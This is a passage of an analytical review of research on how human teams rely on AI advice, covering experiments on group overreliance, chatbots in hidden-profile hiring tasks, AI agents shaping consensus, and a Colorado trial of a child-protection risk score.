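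The match may be a coincidence, since real members influence one another and some cases are harder than others. A comparison of the pairs with the groups of three would help to test it. If the explanation is correct, though, an organisation could reduce its teams' overreliance simply by giving them another way to settle a split, which may be easier than changing how much each member trusts the AI. (Asking someone to argue against the recommendation is a different remedy.)

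One of the study's findings fits poorly with this explanation. Chiang and colleagues used participants' answers in an earlier session without AI to work out how far race and the seriousness of the charge swayed each person's predictions. They called a group highly diverse if even its two most similar members leaned in opposite directions on at least one of these. Highly diverse groups followed the AI in 60% of cases, compared with 75% for the other groups (p = 0.033). If the AI breaks ties, they should have followed it more than the other groups did, because they should split more often.

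The diverse groups were no more accurate than the others. They were also less even-handed with pairs of profiles that differed only in race, tending to rate the Black defendant as lower risk. But only 13 groups were diverse, compared with 79 that were not, and a group of two counts as diverse more easily than a group of three, in which each member has to differ from both of the others. Chiang and colleagues warn against reading much into the result.

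### Logic puzzles and quiz questions

Natali, Marconi and colleagues, in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They gave 19 logic puzzles to master's students in Italy. Of these students, 22 worked alone with an AI, while the rest worked in teams of four. The "AI" was a mock-up chat assistant with scripted answers, 13 right and six wrong. The first nine were all right so that participants would come to trust it.

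Everyone first answered each puzzle privately. Some teams then discussed it and agreed on an answer before they saw the AI's, while others saw the AI's answer before they talked. Because the researchers had first answers, they could count how often wrong advice turned a right answer into a wrong one. This happened significantly less often in teams than among individuals. Teams and individuals did not differ significantly in how often they stuck with a wrong answer after right advice.

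Teams that saw the AI first finished with 79% of the puzzles right and teams that talked first with 75%, compared with 69% for individuals and 68% for the AI. But there were very few teams. Natali and colleagues report six, though their statistics imply seven, three of which saw the AI first. They found no significant difference between any arrangement's accuracy and the AI's, even though they too treated repeated answers as independent, in this case the 19 from each team.

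Natali and colleagues' conclusion that discussion produced most of the benefit is also doubtful. The teams that talked first would have made 38 errors in total if they had pooled their private answers, weighted by confidence. Discussion reduced this to 32, and a further minute with the AI's answer reduced it to 19. These teams resisted bad advice somewhat better than individuals did, but seeing the AI's answer still helped them more than discussion did.

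The quiz players in *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) also rejected most bad advice. In two tournaments, 23 experienced players formed nine teams of up to three, and each team drafted two AI systems per game from a pool of 16. In the relevant part of the game, the players conferred and gave an answer, saw the two AIs' answers with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer for points.

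The players' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, compared with 59.4% for an AI picked at random and 81.7% for the final answers. When a team was wrong and at least one AI was right, the team failed to adopt the right answer in 3.9% of cases, and it abandoned a right answer for a wrong one in 1.7%. Gor and colleagues describe this as mainly a problem of underreliance, which fits the two error rates, but these experts were not reluctant to use AI. They had no confident answer of their own about half the time, and in those cases they adopted an AI's answer 96.3% of the time.

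Teams also relied heavily on agreement between the AIs, which accounted for about 55% of the revised answers that Gor and colleagues analysed. All of these answers were right, but the analysis left out cases in which the team and both AIs were all wrong, so it overstates how reliable such agreement was. Agreement between an AI and the team misled teams more often. When one AI repeated a team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, the team missed the right answer in 64.5% of cases, though there were only 31. When neither AI supported a team's right answer, the team abandoned it in 12.9% of 62 cases.

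The tournaments don't show that groups use AI agreement more than individuals do, because nobody in them played alone. Tsuchiya and Baba's solo participants were also drawn to unanimous AIs, though they kept their own judgments more often in the reoffending and dating tasks than in the income task.

### Two comparisons from the workplace

An older experiment found no difference between individuals and pairs. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes simulated flights by 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. The journal version is *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000). An automated aid told participants when to respond to gauges and map positions, but it failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. Participants knew that the gauges and map were always accurate.

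On average they still missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and obeyed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Neither a second crew member nor an on-screen reminder to verify each instruction made a significant difference to either number. Explaining to participants in advance that people make these errors reduced the number of wrong instructions they obeyed from 3.84 to 2.59. In the pairs, only the pilot pressed the buttons, and the co-pilot had to do multiplication problems as well as monitor the instruments, so the pairs were more like a busy person with a busy assistant than two people deliberating.

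In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026) assigned 791 Procter & Gamble employees to develop a product idea alone or in pairs, with or without a generative AI system. The tasks were real problems from the employees' own business units, and managers were to see the best proposals. Many individuals and many pairs kept more than three-quarters of the AI's sentences in their final text, but Dell'Acqua and colleagues did not test whether the two differed. It is also impossible to say which relied too much on the AI, because a product idea is not simply right or wrong.

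The clearest result on group size is that AI reduced pairs' advantage over individuals in proposal quality from 0.24 standard deviations to 0.02. Pairs with AI were still the most likely to produce a proposal in the top tenth. When participants had to choose the best of their own five ideas, pairs without AI succeeded about 50% of the time, and people with AI, alone or in pairs, about 37%. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that AI feedback is too agreeable to encourage criticism, but they did not test this.

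### Why the results differ

| | Chiang and colleagues | Natali and colleagues | Gor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Anonymous strangers online | Students in the same room | Experienced quiz players |
| Task | Predict reoffending | Solve logic puzzles | Answer quiz questions |
| Accuracy without AI | 48% (individuals) | 50–58% (pooled first answers) | 43% (teams) |
| Accuracy of the AI | 57% | 68% | 59% |
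| Answer before seeing the AI? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can members show that an answer is right? | No | Usually | Often |
| Solo participants for comparison? | Yes | Yes | No |

Part of the conflict comes from differences in how the studies measure overreliance. The 68% that Chiang and colleagues found in groups follows the older convention, whereas the 1.7% that Gor and colleagues found in teams counts only right answers that a team gave up, so the two figures don't show whether crowdworkers overrely more than quiz players. But Natali and colleagues compared groups with individuals on a single measure, and their result conflicts with that of Chiang and colleagues.

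AI quality probably explains little of the conflict. In all three studies, the AI was roughly 10 to 17 points more accurate than people working without it, so following it fairly often was sensible.

Whether members can check an answer is a better candidate explanation. A student who has solved a puzzle can show the others why the AI is wrong, and a quiz player can point to a clue that rules out its answer, whereas people in a chatroom can't prove to each other whether someone will reoffend. In the pilot for the reoffending study, at least a fifth of people disagreed with the majority on 80% of the cases. When nobody can prove who is right, an AI's prediction is a convenient way to end the disagreement. But being able to check is not enough. Skitka's pairs had perfectly accurate gauges in front of them and still followed the aid's wrong instructions. In a group, each member may assume that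 another is checking.

The studies also differed in when people saw the advice. The students and quiz players had already committed to an answer, while the crowdworkers saw the AI's prediction along with the case. A prior answer gives members something to defend. Quiz teams rejected correct advice 16.9% of the time when they were confident in a wrong answer and 1.1% of the time when they were unsure. This fits the conjecture about weak and strong opinions, and suggests groups may follow an AI more than individuals do when everyone is unsure, and less when somebody knows the answer. No experiment has yet tested this by varying only whether people answer before seeing the advice, or only the kind of question.

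Incentives could matter too. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes an experiment in which 450 people worked alone on puzzles. A 20-cent bonus combined with immediate feedback raised the rate at which they rejected faulty advice from 20% to 42%. The crowdworkers who predicted reoffending could earn twice that bonus per case but got no feedback on the cases that counted. Money alone may therefore do less to help people reject bad advice than learning immediately that the AI was wrong. Quiz players could win prizes and see over several rounds which AIs did well. However, mistakes in these experiments didn't harm anyone. A wrong prediction about a defendant cost the participant 40 cents but did not affect the defendant.

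### Crowdworkers and standing teams

The people who meet every week on a tumour board or a child protection panel differ from the crowdworkers in ways that could make them rely on AI more or less. Expertise seems to make people moderately better at resisting wrong advice. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of individuals judging tutoring decisions, experienced tutors answered 66% of questions incorrectly when the AI's suggestion was wrong, compared with 76% for crowdworkers. Tutors and crowdworkers did not differ significantly when they saw no suggestions.

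Members of real teams also know one another. A surgeon learns over the years which colleague is usually right about scans, and may take that colleague's objection to the AI more seriously than a stranger's. She may also keep quiet if her boss favours the AI's answer. Anonymous participants with animal avatars have no boss, reputation or future meetings to consider, so studying them cannot show how these affect reliance on AI. Six cases are also too few to show what happens when a team has used the same AI for months. The quiz teams became much better at choosing between two AIs that disagreed, picking the right one 27% of the time early on and 75% later. A hospital team might learn in the same way if it found out how its cases ended, or it might stop checking an AI that was nearly always right.

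The Procter & Gamble experiment paired professionals for only a day, and the quiz players worked with their real teammates but had no patients or clients. None of these studies compares an established professional team with its own members working alone on the same cases with the same AI. Until one does, the finding that groups rely more on AI applies only to strangers who have to agree quickly on a question none of them can answer with much confidence.

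## How does AI change what members of a distributed team share and agree on?

In most of the experiments on reliance, every group member had the same facts about a case. Members of a distributed team often hold different facts, so even if they all reason well, they can reach a wrong decision because they haven't shared enough of what they know. AI might help by supplying facts that members leave out. It might also reduce how much they talk to each other, or change the words they use to agree.

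### Four pilots and forty facts

In *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025) gave teams of German-speaking students a hidden profile task about hiring. Each team acted as an airline's selection committee and chose one of four candidates for a job flying long-distance routes. There were ten facts about each candidate, some good (one could concentrate for long periods) and some bad (one was said to be a know-all). Each member received six facts about each candidate, four that everyone received and two that no one else did.

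| | What one member knows | What two members know together | What all three know together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma | 3 good, 3 bad | 5 good, 3 bad | 7 good, 3 bad |
| Alpha, Beta and Delta (each) | 4 good, 2 bad | 4 good, 4 bad | 4 good, 6 bad |

A member who counts only her own facts ranks Gamma last, although Gamma is the best candidate by a wide margin. Two members who tell each other everything they have read have enough information to prefer Gamma, without hearing from the rest of the committee.

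Groups often fail at such tasks anyway, partly because a fact that more members know has more chances to be mentioned. If each of the three members has a 40% chance of mentioning any fact she knows, a fact that only one member knows comes up 40% of the time, while a fact that all three know comes up 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³).

People also find shared facts more convincing, because they can confirm a fact they have read themselves but have to take a new one on trust. Many groups spend little time discussing facts. They compare preferences and look for a majority, and this is also when an AI is useful for breaking a tie. In a hidden profile, members base those preferences on incomplete facts, and most prefer the wrong option.

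Zercher and colleagues first ran the task with 25 teams of three people and no AI. Members had ten minutes to memorise their facts and up to 30 minutes to talk face to face. They knew each of them held some facts the others lacked, and that one candidate was the best. They still mentioned only 39% of the facts that only one member held, compared with 58% of the facts everyone held. Seven of the 25 teams chose Gamma, about as many as would have by guessing. In six of those seven, at least one member had preferred Gamma before the discussion.

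### A chatbot with all the facts, or some of them

Another 56 teams could question a chatbot called Alex, which ran on GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old. In 28 of these teams, three people worked with a chatbot that had all 40 facts and recommended Gamma. In the other 28, two people worked with a chatbot that had only the facts a third member would have had, so, like most human members, it recommended one of the weaker candidates. The researchers told the teams that the chatbot had relevant information, but not how much.

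| | People only | AI with all the facts | AI with some of the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the best candidate | 28% | 68% | 29% |
| Mentioned facts that everyone had | 58% | 82% | 86% |
| Mentioned facts that one member had | 39% | 79% | 58% |
| Followed the AI's recommendation | – | 79% | 41% |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | – | 3.47 | 3.21 |

The fully informed chatbot more than doubled the success rate, apparently mostly by listing facts. Of the 22 teams that got it to list all the information it had, 18 chose Gamma, compared with only one of the six that didn't. The teams decided what to ask, so the more careful ones may have been more likely both to request the list and to choose well.

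The condition is also unusually favourable, because a chatbot has every fact only if someone has entered them all. The Toronto reviewer, for example, knows things about the clinic's applicant that aren't in the file. She could type them into the foundation's system, but she could just as easily tell her colleagues. The result is therefore most relevant to teams whose knowledge is already written down but whose members have each read only part of it, as may happen with a long case file.

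The partly informed chatbot made teams talk more but didn't improve their choices. Members spent more time on facts that only the chatbot held than on facts that only one person held, although one of the two comparisons was not significant in the stricter test. They also asked the chatbot for advice and questioned its answers more often than the other teams did. But they mostly returned to the candidates they had initially preferred. Eight of these teams chose Gamma, and each included someone who had preferred Gamma from the start.

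Zercher and colleagues think the members discounted facts they could not check. When the chatbot had all the facts, at least one member had also read each one and could confirm it. When it had only a third member's facts, eight of them were new to everyone. In the videos, members seemed more surprised by new facts from the chatbot than by new facts from a colleague, and this may have led them to doubt the rest of its information.

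This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't isolate it. The partly informed chatbot also recommended the wrong candidate, so members had good reason to distrust it, and its teams had two people instead of three. To test the explanation, researchers would have to give all teams the same chatbot, with the same facts and recommendation, and let only some of them check the facts.

Distrust can't be the full explanation, because the two people in each of these teams together had enough facts to find Gamma without help. Researchers could compare the final choice with the chatbot's recommendation in 22 of the teams. Thirteen rightly rejected the recommendation, but at least five of them then picked another of the weaker candidates. They failed to pool what they knew, which is an old problem in teams, and using the chatbot didn't solve it.

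### Facts in the first half or the second

The same facts may help a team more if they arrive early. Yan and Gurkan (2023), in *It depends on the timing*, had 47 teams of four meet on Zoom to rank five new energy drinks by likely profit. The members had different information packets and 15 minutes to talk. A chatbot posted three important facts in the chat, two minutes apart. It started at the beginning of the discussion in about half of the teams and at the midpoint in the rest.

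Teams that got chatbot messages early averaged 8.24 out of 12, and teams that got them late averaged 6.54. Every team had a chatbot, so the late messages may have raised scores somewhat, had no effect or lowered them.

Yan and Gurkan suggest a "ripple effect", in which people see the chatbot sharing facts and start to do the same. As evidence, they report that during the first half, the teams with a chatbot scored higher on a software measure of analytical language (30.3 compared with 22.6). Members of these teams also rated information from teammates as more valuable relative to the chatbot's (4.2 compared with 3.8 on a five-point scale). But the software measures how people speak, not how many facts they share. Timing is another possible explanation. The early teams had all three facts after four minutes and could use them for another eleven, while the late teams got the third fact with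 three and a half minutes left.

Early input from the AI probably helped here because the chatbot posted true facts, following a script written by the researchers, and didn't recommend a product. Each fact was already in at least one member's packet, so somebody could always confirm it. By contrast, a score that everyone sees first can pull five reviewers towards the same mistake. A team might therefore do well to get facts from an AI early and its verdict late, but Yan and Gurkan didn't test verdicts.

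### An assistant for each member

In both experiments, the whole team saw the same chatbot's answers. At work, people often consult an AI alone and choose what to pass on to their colleagues.

*We Ran a Research Sprint with AI* (Sankaran and Banerjee, 2026) describes a small pilot at Microsoft in which twelve researchers in three teams had 100 minutes to produce an empirical paper, using Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot as they liked. A silent observer in each team kept a log of AI uses and their outcomes. Of the 33 uses recorded, the teams accepted the output once and modified it five times. The observers recorded no outcome for the other 27, a gap that would make it harder for a team to explain a decision later.

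Some of those 27 outputs may have gone into the paper without discussion. Sankaran and Banerjee acknowledge that the observers may also have been too busy to write down what happened. The participants' comments are more informative. All three teams complained that they had too much AI output to read and combine. One person wrote that "AI is a multiplier for personal work, not team work". Claude drafted a hypothesis summary for one member of another team, but it had so many unexplained acronyms that the other members struggled to follow it. One team decided to design its experiment without AI, and all three said they would rather have worked through the stages one after another than in parallel.

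From this, Sankaran and Banerjee propose that private assistants produce material faster than a team can evaluate it, and that private sessions with an AI replace conversation between colleagues. The pilot can't confirm either idea because it had no comparison team working without AI, nobody scored the papers, and 12 people trying to write a paper in 100 minutes would probably have struggled to keep up with each other even without AI.

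Bringing the AI into the conversation doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Sankaran and Banerjee also describe a field experiment by Farach and colleagues with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap. Some pairs talked a task through aloud, then had Copilot draft a document from the transcript. These pairs were much less likely to produce a document at all, and the documents they did produce scored about 5 points lower on a 22-point scale. The sessions took place at different times and different numbers of people dropped out, so it is hard to say how much of this was due to the method.

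### One assistant between two

If private assistants separate colleagues, a team might be better off with fewer assistants. In *Why unequal AI access enhances team productivity*, Han and Ren (2025) had 60 pairs in Shanghai write two press releases. Every pair wrote the first, about an electric bicycle, without AI. For the second, about augmented-reality glasses, in 40 pairs one randomly chosen member could use the Chinese chatbot Kimi, and in the other 20 both members could. Marketing professionals then rated the texts without knowing who had used AI.

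| | Neither member had AI | One member had AI | Both members had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality (1 to 7) | 4.98 | 5.65 | 5.25 |
| Time taken (minutes) | 30.5 | 10.0 | 15.2 |
| Difference between what the two members said (higher = more different) | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.51 |

Pairs with one AI user wrote better texts than pairs with two, and finished about five minutes sooner. This comparison is fairly sound because both groups did the same tasks in the same order and had performed about equally well on the first. The figures for pairs without AI are less useful because they come from everyone's first task, so practice and the change of product could explain some of the later improvement.

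Han and Ren think that a pair keeps two distinct perspectives when only one member uses AI. These pairs disagreed more, and disagreement was associated with greater differences in what the members said and with better texts. One member also tended to ask most of the questions, which was associated with finishing faster. When both members had AI, they may have started from similar output. But Han and Ren didn't vary how much people disagreed, and their measure of difference compares what two people said aloud, which is a rough guide to how differently they were thinking. Pairs with two chatbots may also have had more drafts to reconcile.

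The finding may not carry over to a hidden profile, a task in which members must pool what each of them knows to find the right answer. Both members had the same product information, and a press release has no right answer. If only one member of a funding panel used AI, that person would have more power than a co-writer does, because the others would know only what that person told them about the AI's output.

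### What happens when some of the members are AI agents

An AI can also be a participant in a conversation. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, put people and AI agents in online sessions of 24 participants. Everyone saw the same abstract figure made of geometric pieces. In each of 40 rounds, the software paired participants at random, and each partner separately wrote one sentence describing the figure. The partners then saw each other's sentences and earned more money the more similar their sentences were. Participants knew that a partner might be an AI, but not how many AIs there were.

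Groups of people gradually settle on a common description in this game. Chen and colleagues measured how closely each group agreed by comparing the meaning of all the final sentences, on a scale where 1 means everyone wrote the same thing.

| AI agents among the 24 participants | Similarity of the final descriptions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.53 |
| 12 | 0.59 |
| 18 | 0.73 |

A few agents seemed to help the group agree. With eight or twelve agents, it agreed much less than people did on their own. With 18, it agreed about as well as before, but on a different kind of description. With only three agents, people compared the figure to something familiar, typically using words such as "rabbit" and "sit". With 18, the group listed the figure's parts, using words such as "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical". Another language model rated how much each description relied on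 comparisons with real things, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average fell from 0.80 to 0.05.

The agents' influence came largely from their similarity. They all ran on the same model, so they wrote similar sentences from the first round, and they changed their wording less than people did. A person who met several agents in a row read much the same description each time and had a financial reason to copy it. In sessions with eight or more agents, people moved significantly further towards the agents' initial wording than the agents moved towards theirs. With eight agents, the agents had more influence per head than people on which words survived, but less on the underlying way of seeing the figure. With 12 or more, they influenced that way of seeing more than they influenced the words.

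Chen and colleagues also ran three further sessions with eight agents. When they told the agents to stick to their own wording, the group agreed even less, but the agents influenced the ideas more. When they told the agents to imitate their partners, agreement didn't change significantly and the agents had less influence. When they used a smaller, less consistent model, the similarity score rose to 0.73. So the number of agents may matter less than how consistently they repeat themselves.

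People noticed some of this. They agreed with the group's final description less after the session with 18 agents than after the session with three (p = 0.004). They were also more likely to say that AI had led the group, though the evidence for that difference is weaker (p = 0.060). In the sessions with three to 12 agents, people were less willing to adopt a sentence if they thought an AI had written it, but in the session with 18 they were more willing.

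Consensus requires every member to accept the result, so the group with 18 agents had a weaker consensus than its score of 0.73 suggests, even though its sentences matched. An organisation that judges agreement by how similar its members' written comments are could also overestimate it, particularly if the members drafted the comments with the same AI.

The evidence is thin, however. Judging by the number of people in each condition, Chen and colleagues appear to have run one session for each row of the table, and the session with 18 agents had only six people. Participants in a session influence one another, so a catchy phrase in an early round could change the result for all 24 participants. The drop at eight agents is the best-supported part of the pattern because agreement was also low in the two extra sessions with the same model, whereas the increase at 18 agents rests on a single session.

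The participants were also students at Chinese universities writing in English, who may have been more willing than native speakers to borrow a fluent sentence. They were paid to match each other, and the game gave them no reward for voicing disagreement, which members of a funding panel are supposed to do.

### Remote teams that met live

Several of these groups worked remotely. Yan and Gurkan's teams met on Zoom. In Dell'Acqua and colleagues' study, pairs of Procter & Gamble employees, one from research and development and one from the commercial side, worked over Microsoft Teams with one person sharing a screen. Pairs with AI didn't produce significantly better proposals than pairs without it (p = 0.242).

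AI did change the kind of ideas people proposed. Without it, researchers tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones, but people from both backgrounds produced more balanced proposals when they used it. AI can apparently supply some of the general knowledge that a colleague from another department would bring, but not what only that colleague knows, such as a customer's complaint nobody has written down.

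In *Simply Incorporating Generative AI into Groups Is Not Enough*, Kamada, Manakitrungrueng and Yuizono (2025) had 24 remote participants brainstorm in groups of three, communicating only by text on Slack. In 15-minute sessions, they discussed how to attract more customers to a café or a cinema. Group members came up with an average of 8.1 ideas of their own per group when they shared an AI agent in the channel, compared with 17.4 without it. The quality of their ideas didn't change significantly.

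Kamada and colleagues suggest that people relied on the AI or left the work to others. But every group brainstormed without AI first and with AI second, so some of the drop may be due to tiredness. Their participants were also trying to produce ideas, and a team choosing between two options may not need as many.

The people in all the experiments described here took part at the same time, whether they were in one room, on a video call or typing. Partners in the 40-round game wrote separately, but they had about a minute per round. So we can't tell from these results how AI affects a team whose members contribute hours apart.

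The difference could go in either direction. A reviewer who reads the discussion later has time to check a fact that an AI supplied, which the pilot-selection teams couldn't do, and she can still read the facts her colleagues posted. But she also reads their preferences before stating her own, and what she adds may come too late to change their minds. Yan and Gurkan's late chatbot joined a conversation after seven and a half minutes, while the Toronto reviewer joins hers after several hours.

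## What happened when child protection teams were given a risk score?

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomised trial in a large Colorado county, where teams of social workers could consult a risk score when they met to decide which reported families to investigate. When teams had access to the score, children later made fewer hospital visits of the kinds associated with abuse and neglect. Why this happened is less clear, and the trial can't show whether a team used the score better than one person would have.

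### The morning meeting

Three or four teams met each weekday morning to review newly reported families. Each team had about five members, including at least one supervisor, drawn from a pool of about 170 workers. Typically, one member looked up records while another typed notes into a shared document. The teams sent an investigator in about 30% of cases. Some of the other families got voluntary services, but many never learned that anyone had reported them.

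The score ranked children from 1 to 20 by the predicted chance that the agency would place them in foster care within two years. That chance was under 0.5% for a score of 1, 14% for a score of 15 and 48% for a score of 20. The Centre for Social Data Analytics developed the tool and trained it on about 500,000 records of past reports. Given one child who later went into foster care and one who didn't, the model assigns the first child the higher risk 76% of the time.

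Most of this predictive power came from the household's past contact with child protection. The model did not use race or the allegation the team was meeting to discuss. A child with no history could therefore get a low score despite a clear allegation of sexual abuse, which state law requires the agency to investigate. Workers could look up nearly all the information behind the score themselves.

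One team member read the allegation aloud, and then someone, usually the supervisor, opened the tool and read out the score. The team then talked until everyone agreed on what to do. Managers encouraged teams to check the score but did not require it. Teams wrote down a score in 73% of the cases where one was available, and probably looked at it in a few more.

### How the trial worked

The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. Software randomly assigned each household to have its scores shown or hidden, and a household kept its assignment if someone reported it again. The same teams worked both with and without scores, so differences in skill between teams should not skew the comparison.

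A coding error in the assignment overwrote some records, so Grimon and Mills excluded 238 children. An attempted correction then moved 80 children from the hidden group to the shown group, and made large sibling groups more likely to have their scores shown if no mother was listed. Grimon and Mills adjusted for the number of siblings. They also recalculated the results under an extreme assumption about the children who switched groups, which reduced the main effect by about a fifth and left it just short of significance even at the 10% level (p = 0.101).

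### Fewer hospital visits

Grimon and Mills counted six kinds of hospital visit, starting 30 days after the report, and averaged them into a "harm index". The index gives rare events, such as a doctor's diagnosis of maltreatment, the same weight as common ones.

| | Visits per child without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, urgent or trauma visits | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
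| Injuries | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visits | 0.137 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Exposure to drugs or other substances | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.142 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |
| Harm index | – | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |

The 21% fall in injuries amounts to about one fewer hospital visit for every 29 children. The true effect could range from a 43% fall to a 2% rise. All six kinds of visit became less common, but only the result for the combined index is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level, and it barely qualifies.

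The researchers had some freedom in choosing that index. Their entry in the AEA RCT Registry (2020), a public register of economics experiments, originally listed several hospital outcomes but no way of combining them. They added more detail about the outcomes in September 2022, after the trial had ended but before they received the hospital records. Most other ways of combining the visits gave similar results. The simplest, a count of separate visits, gave a weaker result (p = 0.100).

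Much of the improvement came from very few children. The proportion with extreme harm, meaning the top 1% of the index, was 1.5% without the score and about 0.6% with it, or roughly 31 children compared with 16. Grimon and Mills had not planned this comparison. They found no significant change in repeat reports about the same children or in foster care placements, although the trial was too small to detect even a fairly large change in placements.

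### Results by group

When teams did not have the score, some groups of children came to more harm than others. The gaps appeared to shrink when teams had it, but none of the changes was statistically significant.

| Compared with other children | Children in the group | Gap in harm without the score | Change in the gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black children | 170 | 0.38 | −0.23 | 0.546 |
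| Hispanic children | 816 | 0.18 | −0.15 | 0.164 |
| Girls | 2,452 | 0.09 | −0.07 | 0.101 |
| Children in families receiving food aid | 2,977 | 0.11 | −0.06 | 0.172 |

Earlier versions of the paper reported that these changes were highly significant when tested together, but Grimon and Mills later traced that result to a software problem. They now also report a Bayesian calculation, which assumes that the gaps were equally likely to shrink or grow by any amount up to 200%. Given that assumption and the data, the score is unlikely to have widened the gaps for Hispanic children, girls or poorer families. The data included too few Black children to support the same conclusion for them.

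The score may also have changed which Black children the teams investigated. Among children with below-median scores, teams that weren't given the score investigated Black children about 43 percentage points more often than other children, while teams that were given it showed almost no gap. But some of the groups in this comparison contained only about two dozen Black children. The pre-registered version of the test, which used the full 1–20 scale instead of splitting it at the median, found no significant change.

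### The same number of investigations, but different children

Teams with the score investigated no more families overall, and no more high-scoring children, than teams without it. Whether or not they had the score, teams were about as likely to investigate a child with a high score as a child with a low one. The decision depended heavily on the current allegation, and the agency had already investigated 30% of the highest-scoring children within the past year, which helps explain the similar rates.

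Grimon and Mills conclude that teams with the score chose better among families whose scores were similar. Among children the teams decided not to investigate, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the team had the score, though this difference was significant only at the 10% level. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when teams had the score, compared with 6% when teams did not.

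If better choices explain the whole result, investigations must be very effective. About 70% of children were not investigated, so a fall of 0.06 among them lowers the average for all children by 0.042, most of the total fall of 0.05. The children whom the teams did investigate must therefore have done at least as well as those investigated without the score, even though they were at greater risk. Investigations would have had to prevent nearly all the extra harm expected from that greater risk. This is possible, but both estimates are too imprecise to confirm it.

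The discussion notes give some clues about how the teams' choices improved. Grimon and Mills used software to sort the notes into 131 topics, then tried to predict from the topics whether a team had the score. The predictions were only slightly better than chance (about 0.55 on an accuracy measure where chance is 0.5). They also searched the notes for particular words. Teams with the score mentioned siblings or custody in about 63% of cases, compared with 59% for teams without it (p = 0.059), and used words about time or urgency, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate", in 69% of cases, compared with 65% (p = 0.039).

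The researchers think the score helped because it summarised a family's history, which left the team freer to consider what had changed. Almost all of the fall in the harm index came from complicated cases, such as those with notes containing "unclear" or a question mark, or those the team discussed for at least 15 minutes. This fits the explanation, but children in complicated cases also tended to come to more harm without the score, so there was more harm to prevent.

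The word counts are weak evidence of a shift in attention. In an earlier draft, Grimon and Mills said they grouped words according to their theory after two other methods had found no patterns in the notes. A scribe who has just written down scores for three children may be more likely to type "siblings", whatever the team discusses. The notes also contain only what the scribe chose to write, so they can't show whether the score changed anyone's mind.

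### Would the score have done better alone?

Grimon and Mills argue that teams with the score did better than the score alone would have. They could not test this directly, because the law requires some investigations and forbids others regardless of a child's score. Instead, they took the children whose scores were hidden and asked what would have happened if the agency had simply investigated the 30% with the highest scores.

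| | The score alone would investigate | The score alone would not investigate |
|---|---|---|
| The team investigated | Use the actual outcome | Assume the child would have done no worse without an investigation |
| The team did not investigate | Subtract an assumed benefit from the actual harm | Use the actual outcome |

The researchers tried assumed benefits from zero to four standard deviations and set a minimum for harm, since a child can't make fewer than zero hospital visits. In the range they consider realistic, below one standard deviation, the real teams with the score did better than the score alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. The results were similar with larger benefits.

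One of the assumptions strongly favors the score because it implies that investigations did nothing for the low-scoring children the teams chose to visit, including any with a serious allegation and no history. Any benefit to those children would make the teams' decisions look better.

However, the limit of one standard deviation favours the teams. Grimon and Mills justify it partly on the grounds that children who went into foster care had a harm index only about half a standard deviation higher, on average, than other children. But the most seriously harmed children were between 2.6 and 29 standard deviations above the mean, so stopping the abuse of one such child could prevent far more harm than the limit allows.

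Their explanation of the trial's main result also suggests that investigations can have large benefits. If the teams helped children only by investigating some families instead of others, all of the improvement came from those swaps. Suppose the score led them to swap 10% of all children into the investigated group and the same number out. Each swap would have to prevent 0.5 standard deviations of harm on average to produce the overall fall of 0.05. If they swapped only 5%, each swap would have to prevent one standard deviation on average. Nobody knows how many children the teams swapped, so benefits of about that size remain possible, and at that size the calculation no longer clearly favours the teams.

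Grimon and Mills are probably right that this score should not replace the teams, because it ignores the current allegation. Their calculation shows only that full automation had no clear advantage. With few further assumptions, sorting children by score also shows that automation would have led to more investigations of Hispanic and low-income children than the teams carried out.

An earlier draft also gives figures on whether the agency should have required an investigation for every child who scored 20. Among the children with this score whom the teams did not investigate, the harm index was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams did not have the score, and about 0.44 lower when they did (p = 0.071). Once teams had the score, a compulsory rule would therefore have had much less harm to prevent, and it would have increased total investigations by 20%.

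### Did it matter that a team decided?

Grimon and Mills suggest that group discussion may have helped. In their graphs, the score appears to have reduced harm among disadvantaged children more when the team was larger. They plot the estimates with 90% confidence intervals but don't give the numbers in the text or a table. They link the pattern to laboratory evidence that groups can be fairer than individuals in some respects.

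The trial randomised access to the score but not team size. Larger teams may have met on quieter days, handled different cases or included more experienced people. The analysis adjusts for the month and the unit but can't remove all such differences. It also divides already small groups of children by team size, which makes chance patterns more likely. Nobody in the trial decided alone, so even a reliable difference between teams of four and six would be weak evidence about how one person would decide.

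*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) describes a separate trial with individual decision-makers. It covered 4,752 reports in Northampton County, where supervisors received a risk score with the usual records. Foster placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. The Colorado teams, by contrast, did not act more often on high scores. But the supervisors worked in a different agency with a different tool, and they were deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny, so the difference in results may have nothing to do with working in a team.

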